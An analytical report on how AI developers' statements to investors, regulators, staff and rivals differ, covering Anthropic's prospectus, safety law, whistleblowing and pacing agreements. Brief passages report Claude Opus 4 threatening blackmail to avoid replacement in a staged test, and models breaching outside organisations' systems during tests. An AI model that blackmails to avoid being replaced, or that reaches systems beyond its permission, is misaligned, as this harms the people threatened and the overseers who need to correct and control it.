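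There is a wider gap between the S-1 and what Amodei said on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to give in to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does. The Straits Times reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 emphasised that Anthropic needs to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

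Mowshowitz's reading is a little too strong, because Anthropic did slow one project by itself when it delayed pretraining. But the S-1, which would lead a reader to expect short delays, is a better guide than the speech, which might lead a reader to expect unlimited ones. American courts usually dismiss suits over vague assurances, which they call puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Amodei's promise depends on the company's own confidence, so a shareholder would struggle to prove that he had broken it.

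In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the letter in a list of Anthropic's failings and noted that the company had later walked it back. Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

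In its S-1, Anthropic told investors something closer to the view that the letter had rejected. The filing cites the recent incidents as an example of unintended results of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CBS News reports that the company also describes gaining access to third-party systems as a kind of "misaligned behavior" whose consequences could become more severe.

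This is the clearest contradiction, although "misaligned behavior" is a weaker claim than "misaligned goals", since a model can do something its user did not intend without having a goal of its own. The S-1 also came after the letter, so Anthropic may have changed its mind. But the difference is in the direction that the legal incentives favor, because understating the problem to investors could lead to a lawsuit, while understating it to Congress might lead to lighter regulation.

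Anthropic tells investors that future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid being shut down. IBTimes UK notes that the company does not allege that Claude does this now. But in May 2025, Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4 that described a staged test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs.

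The word "could" is accurate for ordinary use, but it may lead a reader to conclude wrongly that nobody has yet seen the behaviour. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over similar wording. Alphabet had described a security risk as hypothetical after a related problem had already occurred. Anthropic's published test results give it some protection that Alphabet lacked, because anyone who looked could see that the behaviour had occurred.

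### Speaking out as a business risk

Nolan reports that Anthropic's risk factors also include its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation. The dispute began over military use of Claude, and the Pentagon later designated the company a security risk to its suppliers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes an August court ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

In October 2025, Clark replied to David Sacks that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A year later, investors were reading that the same administration was a threat to the business. Relations had worsened in between, so the two accounts probably don't contradict each other.

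When a company admits to potential investors that its public positions have lost it business, those positions become more believable, because the company would rather not tell investors about the loss. In this case the admission adds little credibility, because the dispute had been in the news for months and leaving it out would have been reckless.

### Extraordinary or understated

The press mostly found Anthropic's IPO filing alarming. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranks its risk factors among the most extreme in the history of share offerings, and the Hindustan Times called the filing one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade. David Hsu, who teaches technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace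 safety. "This is not an ordinary technology risk", he wrote.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He objects that it mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats getting models to do what people want as mostly an ordinary engineering problem.

The two readings use different standards. Software companies aren't expected to mention the end of humanity in a prospectus, so almost any mention is extraordinary by comparison with other filings. But the filing is mild compared with Hubinger's estimate, or with Amodei's warning in September, recalled by Boston 25 News, that AI might within a year lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. Anthropic's own earlier statements are the better standard for judging whether it tells different audiences different things, and by that standard Mowshowitz is largely right. Some of the filing's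 flat tone, however, comes from the requirement that a prospectus explain how a danger would affect the business.

His other charge, that the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, is unusual, because companies more often exaggerate their sacrifices. Amodei had claimed such sacrifices elsewhere. In October he wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In a reply to Calvin he listed others, including strict filtering of biological questions and a contribution of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial sacrifices.

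If Anthropic really intends to give up a lot of money for safety, failing to disclose that would be legally risky, because shareholders could say they weren't warned. Much of the warning is on the cover page, which states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, will choose a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters.

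This structure lets Anthropic's leaders choose safety over profit but hardly requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Investors have therefore learned who will make these decisions, but little about what the decisions will be.

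Customers can also read what Anthropic tells investors in the filing. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Anthropic also warned investors that minors may be more susceptible to harmful content, and that some capabilities might emerge only after release. In the same filing, it describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for sales to their employers. A parent choosing a chatbot would want to see the warnings about mental health and minors, but is unlikely to look for them in a securities filing.

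### Amendments and the listing

The amendments that the press reported concerned money. On 2 November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results (Tsai, *Anthropic S-1*, 2026) but still gave no price range, number of shares or date (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing*, 2026). Revenue had grown 47 percent from the previous quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million had become a loss of $567 million. Later that month, Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share, and on 18 November it priced the shares at $83 (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*).

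Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Investors bought the shares despite 93 pages of warnings, as one would expect if they treated most of the warnings as routine.

The listing changed the legal status of Anthropic's other public statements. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors who buy or sell after a misleading essay or social media post can sue under Rule 10b-5, the general American ban on securities fraud. They have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, so these suits are much harder to win than suits over a prospectus. Forecasts with proper warnings are largely protected. Even so, a false claim about when pretraining was due to begin would have been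 riskier in the November essay than in September.

### OpenAI's unpublished draft

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026, which only the regulator could read. Anthropic had done the same on 1 June, with a two-paragraph public notice that gave no price or number of shares. According to AllMind, a company that goes ahead with its offering must publish the S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

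OpenAI's draft filing with the SEC is private, but the company expects others to read it later. It has little reason to tell the SEC one thing and investors another, because investors could compare the versions. This incentive depends on OpenAI selling shares. If it abandons the plan, the public may never see the draft. Investors also cannot sue over a draft if nobody has bought shares under it, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

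Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman said OpenAI postponed its listing to address safety concerns. That is plausible after the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses in training. It is also convenient, because shares in companies that supply AI chips and computing had fallen on worries about cost, and a company that doubted it would get a good price would rather cite safety. The Business Times expects OpenAI to list as early as 2027. OpenAI's S-1 will then show whether it describes the attack to investors as it did to the public, and whether it treats Brockman's political donations as a business risk.

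### Penalties for false claims about safety

Investors can sue because they lost money, so securities law polices claims about safety only indirectly. Other laws police them more directly.

| Law | Statements it covers | Who can act | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11 | The S-1, once the sale takes effect | People who bought the shares | Buyers' losses relative to the offering price |
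| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the developer's own safety framework | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Answers to the European Commission's formal requests for information | The Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Claims that mislead consumers | The FTC | Usually an order to stop; fines for breaking the order |

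SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Only these large developers face penalties. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

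Because of that exemption, the law mainly constrains factual claims, such as whether a company ran a test. A developer that calls the risk low can usually point to some reasoning. For example, Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent evaluator, questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, which would make it difficult to argue that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

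The fine is also small. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million about every eight minutes. If a developer would gain $50 million in sales by overstating its safeguards, and the attorney general would catch it one time in ten, a single $1 million penalty would lower its expected gain by only $100,000. Embarrassment in front of customers and investors would probably deter it more.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise that used to be voluntary can now lead to a fine. In February 2026, Fortune reported the first prominent accusation of a violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied, since the framework required those safeguards only for models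 that could also act autonomously for long periods. Private groups can complain, but only the attorney general can take a developer to court over a violation.

The dispute was about ambiguous wording, and the law gives developers a reason to write more of it. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to create a separate "frontier compliance framework", weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that describes its precautions. He says the compliance version contains no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. A defender could answer that Anthropic would otherwise have weakened the voluntary policy itself. Either way, the difference between the two documents shows which precautions Anthropic will promise when it could be held legally liable for breaking the promise.

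In Europe, the fines for false statements about general-purpose models are much larger. Under the AI Act, most companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent or €15 million if they acted intentionally or negligently. For Anthropic, the limit would be about $137 million based on its 2025 revenue of $4.58 billion, and more than $1 billion based on its 2026 revenue.

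If the questions the Commission sent to developers in August 2026 were formal requests under the Act, a false answer could bring a fine. The rule covers what a company tells the regulator, not the public, so a developer that answers the Commission accurately but reassures its customers too much has not broken it. California's law covers statements to any audience but carries a far smaller penalty.

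The FTC can act against deceptive claims to customers, meaning claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It has used this power on AI products, including in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. The FTC could likewise challenge a company that claimed without evidence that its chatbot was safe for children.

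On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation does not mean the agency has accused them of wrongdoing, and it normally keeps the details confidential. The inquiry may be useful to outsiders mainly because the agency, unlike customers, can demand internal documents and compare what a company's staff knew with what the company advertised.

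Even a finding against a developer would need careful reading, because the government could choose which false statements to pursue, and a court has found that it retaliated against Anthropic. If it punished only companies that had criticised it, developers would learn to avoid offending the administration, and their safety claims might not become any more accurate.

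## What developers tell their employees and their rivals

A developer's employees have already read many of the internal documents that the FTC has to demand, and wrote some of them, so they know much more than the listeners in Farrell and Gibbons's model. Rivals also know more than those listeners because they build similar AI models, and a developer can tell them little about the danger that they couldn't find out themselves. Rivals mainly want to know whether the developer will slow down if they do.

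### How staff can keep a company honest

Suppose a developer gains 4 by claiming precautions it has not taken, and loses 10 if an employee exposes the claim. It will tell the truth if it puts the chance of exposure above 40 percent. If 50 employees know the facts and each has a 2 percent chance of speaking out, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the developer can cut each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 percent, and the developer can expect to gain from the false claim.

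Confidentiality terms can discourage employees from speaking out, and so can share-based pay. If an employee holds $4 million in shares and her disclosure lowers the price by 10 percent, she loses $400,000 even if nobody learns that she was the source. A private company has even more power over her because it can decide who may sell shares and when. Once a company is listed, staff can sell on the market after any waiting period, so speaking out then costs them less.

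How much outsiders can learn from the silence of a company's staff depends on their contracts. If staff are free to speak and don't, they have probably seen nothing badly wrong, but their silence means very little if speaking would cost them their savings. California's SB 53 helps a bit by stopping frontier developers from punishing employees who manage safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to managers. It doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper.

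### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over that period.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 percent.

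The researchers knew what they had received, but according to Fortune nobody had told them clearly how to calculate the 20 percent. Read literally, "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be 5 percent of the total after two years and about 1 percent after four. OpenAI could have said that a four-year promise can't be broken in the tenth month, since most of the computing power might be used later. That defence became much weaker after the company dissolved the team that was supposed to do most of the work.

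Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A few months later he wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that it had said so the previous July. The 2023 pledge, however, was for controlling superintelligent systems. The new wording could cover almost any safety work, including filters on a chatbot's answers, so OpenAI could meet the commitment without giving any more to the research it had originally promised to support.

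### The price of leaving

Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained it and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely. It hardly matters that OpenAI had never used the power, because the threat alone could keep people quiet.

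Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. This is the clearest case of a company changing its terms because of its staff, and it happened only because some of them gave documents to a reporter. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

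Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested. Giving up shares to speak out is good evidence that he believed the warning, though not that it was right.

### Staff who paid to oppose their president

In February 2026, the week Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, Lehane sent OpenAI's staff a memo explaining why the company would not do the same. According to Gold, Lehane's reason was that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. The memo also said that employees could "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support", which applied to both Brockman's donations to Leading the Future and employees who wanted to oppose them.

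Brockman's gift was on the public record, so employees knew little more about it than anyone else, but they did have access to management. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI published its disclaimer on 1 June, and some employees were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show the post to congressional staff.

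The statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy believe he picked one of its two leaders, and neither organisation denied this when asked. The head of Build American AI, the super PAC's affiliated nonprofit, had written in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. The nonprofit's head may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI", but that would still mean people inside the network distinguished between the two less carefully than OpenAI does. OpenAI's claim that it "does not direct" the group was in the present tense, so it could be accurate whatever Lehane did the year before.

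Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven employees went beyond asking questions and gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network Brockman funds. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this. He also gave $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who had publicly welcomed the June statement, gave Guardrails $5,000.

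These donations are better evidence of what the donors believe than anything OpenAI has said about regulation, because the donors spent their own money and risked annoying their employer. However, the seven donors are a tiny part of OpenAI's workforce. Gifts by Anthropic's staff are less informative because they support a group that their boss also supports. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff supplied much of the $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in one quarter, and that Amodei gave $1 million. Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode told Fearn that the people with the best view of the risks are worried. She also offered a reading kinder to OpenAI, that its staff feel able to oppose their leaders openly.

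OpenAI kept saying that Brockman's gift was personal, and as of mid-July Altman had not publicly responded to the employees' donations. But the company did change its position on legislation. After employees expressed disappointment that it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Staff pressure and the shift in public opinion before the elections are both plausible causes.

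### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter which said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign, because it asked governments to make a slowdown possible without asking any employer to slow down, and signatories didn't have to accuse their own companies of anything.

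OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face attack only days earlier. Altman said that he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". In September Amodei used the letter's phrase as the title of his essay and linked to the letter's website. Altman replied that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

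Two chief executives adopted their researchers' phrase within about seven weeks. But the attack would have pushed them in the same direction, and Anthropic had published an essay on a coordinated slowdown in June, before the letter. The researchers may have asked for something their leaders already partly wanted.

### When a rival's word is worth something

Whether a developer can believe a rival who promises to slow down depends on what the rival would gain by racing alone. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the developer's first.

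| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each side wants to slow down if the other does. If the developer promises to slow down and the rival believes it and slows down too, the developer gets a payoff of 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing.

The promise is not self-signaling, though, because a developer that meant to race would make it too. That developer would also like its rival to slow, since it would get 3 instead of 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore thought such promises should carry no weight. Gary Charness tested the idea in an experiment published in 2000 and found that messages helped players reach the better outcome when senders wrote them before choosing what to do. Messages helped much less when the sender had already chosen.

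Even in this friendly game, a developer needs to be quite confident that its rival will slow. Racing guarantees it at least 2, while slowing brings either 4 or nothing, so it should slow only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to slow too. That threshold is harder to reach with several rivals. If there are four, each 90 percent likely to slow, and one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, the chance that all four slow is 66 percent, slightly below the threshold.

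Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, because the sole leader would take most of the market. A promise to slow down is then no more believable than the promise to work hard on Farrell and Rabin's joint project. This is the prisoner's dilemma Axios refers to.

Outside checks can turn this game back into the friendlier one. If inspectors catch a cheat partway through and the other side starts racing again, the cheat gets 5 up to that point and 2 afterwards. Cheating then brings less on average than the 4 from honest slowing if inspectors catch it before two thirds of the period has passed. A cheat caught halfway through, for example, averages 3.5.

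### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June, Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But if there were systems to verify that others had stopped, Anthropic said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too.

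It is reasonable for a developer to promise to slow down only if its rivals do. If rivals gain by racing regardless, an unconditional pledge gives them the lead. If they want to slow down together, a conditional promise gives them a reason to. However, a conditional promise requires nothing of the developer until someone meets the condition, and nobody has built the systems to verify that rivals have slowed down. The wording "We expect that we would" is also closer to a forecast than a commitment.

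The change made Anthropic's later promises harder to believe. The company had kept an unconditional pledge for more than two years, then dropped it as competition intensified, when the pledge would have mattered most. Outsiders don't know whether the old text would soon have forced a pause. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly. A company that cared only about its reputation could have kept the wording and interpreted it leniently.

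### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face with catastrophic results. He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to include authoritarian states.

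The evaluators were the only thing Anthropic promised regardless of what others did. The table separates such promises from the rest, as of September.

| Company | Committed to alone | Left to others, or to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Limits on the pace of development, through coordination with government support |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Consistent federal safety requirements, which it said it would not wait for |
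| SpaceXAI | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing new | An industry-wide standards body that would work with federal agencies |
| Meta | Nothing new | Nothing; Zuckerberg thought companies already had enough incentive |

Altman's reply was the most substantial. He wrote on the day of the essay that OpenAI would match the evaluators, and a day later that it did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. He attached no condition to the promise, and outsiders can at least see whether evaluators arrive. He did not commit OpenAI to any particular pace.

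Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Rivals learn almost nothing from this, because a company that is behind would like the leaders to slow down regardless of its own plans. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, which is what developers do with new models internally.

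Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. He pointed to his company's recent proposal for a standards body. His response could reflect real support, a preference for Google's plan over Anthropic's, or both.

Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that customers will never buy a dangerous product, so companies have strong reasons to correct their models' behaviour themselves. He compared this to a carmaker that does not sell faster cars until it can make them safe. The argument works for harm to buyers but works badly for harm to strangers, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, because they were not the ones deciding whether to buy. His answer may have been the most useful of the five to a rival, who could infer that Meta would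 not join a slowdown on these terms.

By November Anthropic was doing more unilaterally than it had promised. It had delayed pretraining, moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and begun moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. That is probably wise after February, since rivals can see some of what Anthropic does and it can't later break a promise it hasn't made. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos that same month.

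### One essay, several readers

Amodei addressed the September essay mostly to other developers and governments, but he published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was then winning the race and expected to tell investors about a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that applies to everyone keeps the leader ahead, which gives Anthropic a motive unrelated to safety. But a company that feared disaster would also find it easiest to say so when it was ahead.

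Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes much the same charge as Sacks, calling the evaluators a classic way of raising rivals' costs. OpenAI's immediate acceptance counts against this, because the proposer's largest competitor had no reason to volunteer if evaluators mainly hurt competitors. The objection is stronger for smaller companies at the frontier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name".

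Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC in the Trump administration, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can go together, because a company may want permission to cooperate until a law exists. But companies' descriptions of the exemption differed. Amodei's essay described a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Broad" may be the reporter's word, and the companies may not all have asked for the same thing, so the difference doesn't prove much without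 the text of the requests.

The November follow-up was written mainly for a different reader, the incoming Democratic Congress, but it also affected investors. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day's trading. Amodei had offered this as evidence of caution, but investors took it as news that Claude could replace other software companies' products.

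Staff were another audience, and also a way to reach rivals. Amodei wrote in the essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in it. Losing a recruit hurts a company, so this message should be more convincing than a blog post. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

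The evaluators are in effect informed insiders without the restraints that keep real employees quiet. Amodei said that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An evaluator with an employee's access and no shares could report what the company leaves out, though that depends on who pays the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The sum is a small part of Accenture's revenue, but the people doing the evaluations may depend on it heavily. The magazine also reports that a co-founder of one of METR's funders works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

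### What rivals may lawfully agree

American antitrust enforcers are another audience for anything one developer tells another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those between competitors to limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output.

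A developer that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Felstead discusses two stronger designs. In the first, developers sign a formal agreement to pause when a model fails a safety test. A court might condemn this agreement without hearing the safety argument. In the second, each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor who can trigger pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Features such as verification and penalties for cheating would make a promise to slow down credible, but they would also prove an illegal agreement. A promise without them is legally safer but a weaker commitment.

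Good motives may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that price competition would endanger public safety. Lawyers disagree about whether AI is different. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would look more favourably on developers who jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. Joint standards can also be too low. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

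On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and say the companies "confirmed in public" what they had agreed. They also cite Lehane, who said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

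The allegation may fail, since developers can support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. The suit could still change what they say. If lawyers may use a specific public promise as evidence, executives have a reason to be as vague as Musk was, and rivals will learn less from them. In the report's terms, plaintiffs would be subverting an already fragile exchange.

American officials have done little to remove the uncertainty. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2025, so the company's interest in the subject predates its share sale.

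Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Under such a law, rivals would also not need to trust each other's promises. In a November essay, Amodei asked Congress for something close to this, including the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successor. Developers could not have agreed on that wait among themselves without legal risk.

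## How much a gap between statements tells an observer

A developer's speeches, lobbying papers, prospectus and staff memos will differ from one another. How strongly a difference suggests that the company is insincere depends on how much more likely an insincere company would be than a sincere one to produce it. Critics often point out that a difference is consistent with insincerity, but that is true of almost any difference.

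### An example with numbers

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a developer is sincere, meaning it wants binding safety rules for its own models, even at some cost to its profits. An insincere developer wants credit for favouring rules but not the rules themselves. The observer starts with even odds. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions.

A developer says, "Please regulate us." Perhaps 95 percent of sincere developers would say this, but so would 80 percent of insincere ones, because the request is easy to make and sounds responsible. If there were 100 developers of each kind, 95 sincere and 80 insincere ones would say it, so a developer that did would have a 95 in 175, or 54 percent, chance of being sincere.

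The observer then learns that the developer privately lobbied against a specific safety duty. Suppose 90 percent of insincere developers and 40 percent of sincere ones would do this. Sincere developers might lobby because a company that wants rules may still think a particular rule is foolish. Of the developers who made the speech, 38 of the 95 sincere ones and 72 of the 80 insincere ones would also lobby. The chance that the developer is sincere falls to 38 in 110, or about 35 percent.

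Suppose that, instead of lobbying, the developer backs a binding duty that will cost it money. If 30 percent of sincere developers and only 5 percent of insincere ones would do so, there are 28.5 sincere developers for every 4 insincere ones among those that back the duty, and the chance that the developer is sincere rises from 54 to 88 percent.

If a developer didn't back the duty, that would be much weaker evidence, because most sincere developers wouldn't back it either. It would lower the chance that the developer is sincere only from 54 to 47 percent.

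Statisticians divide the two percentages to get a likelihood ratio, which is about 1.2 for the speech, 0.44 for the lobbying and 6 for the costly support. A ratio of 1 means the observer has learned nothing. Only the ratio matters, so 60 and 10 percent would have had the same effect as 30 and 5.

### How the assumptions change the result

The table starts from 54 percent in every row, after the public call for regulation.

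| What the developer does next | Likelihood if sincere | Likelihood if insincere | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies against a duty that hardly any sincere company would mind | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Lobbies against an ordinary duty | 40% | 90% | 35% |
| Lobbies against a badly drafted duty | 85% | 90% | 53% |
| Backs a costly duty that its support may help to pass | 30% | 5% | 88% |
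| Backs a costly duty that has little chance of passing | 30% | 15% | 70% |
| Backs a duty that will pass anyway | 30% | 25% | 59% |

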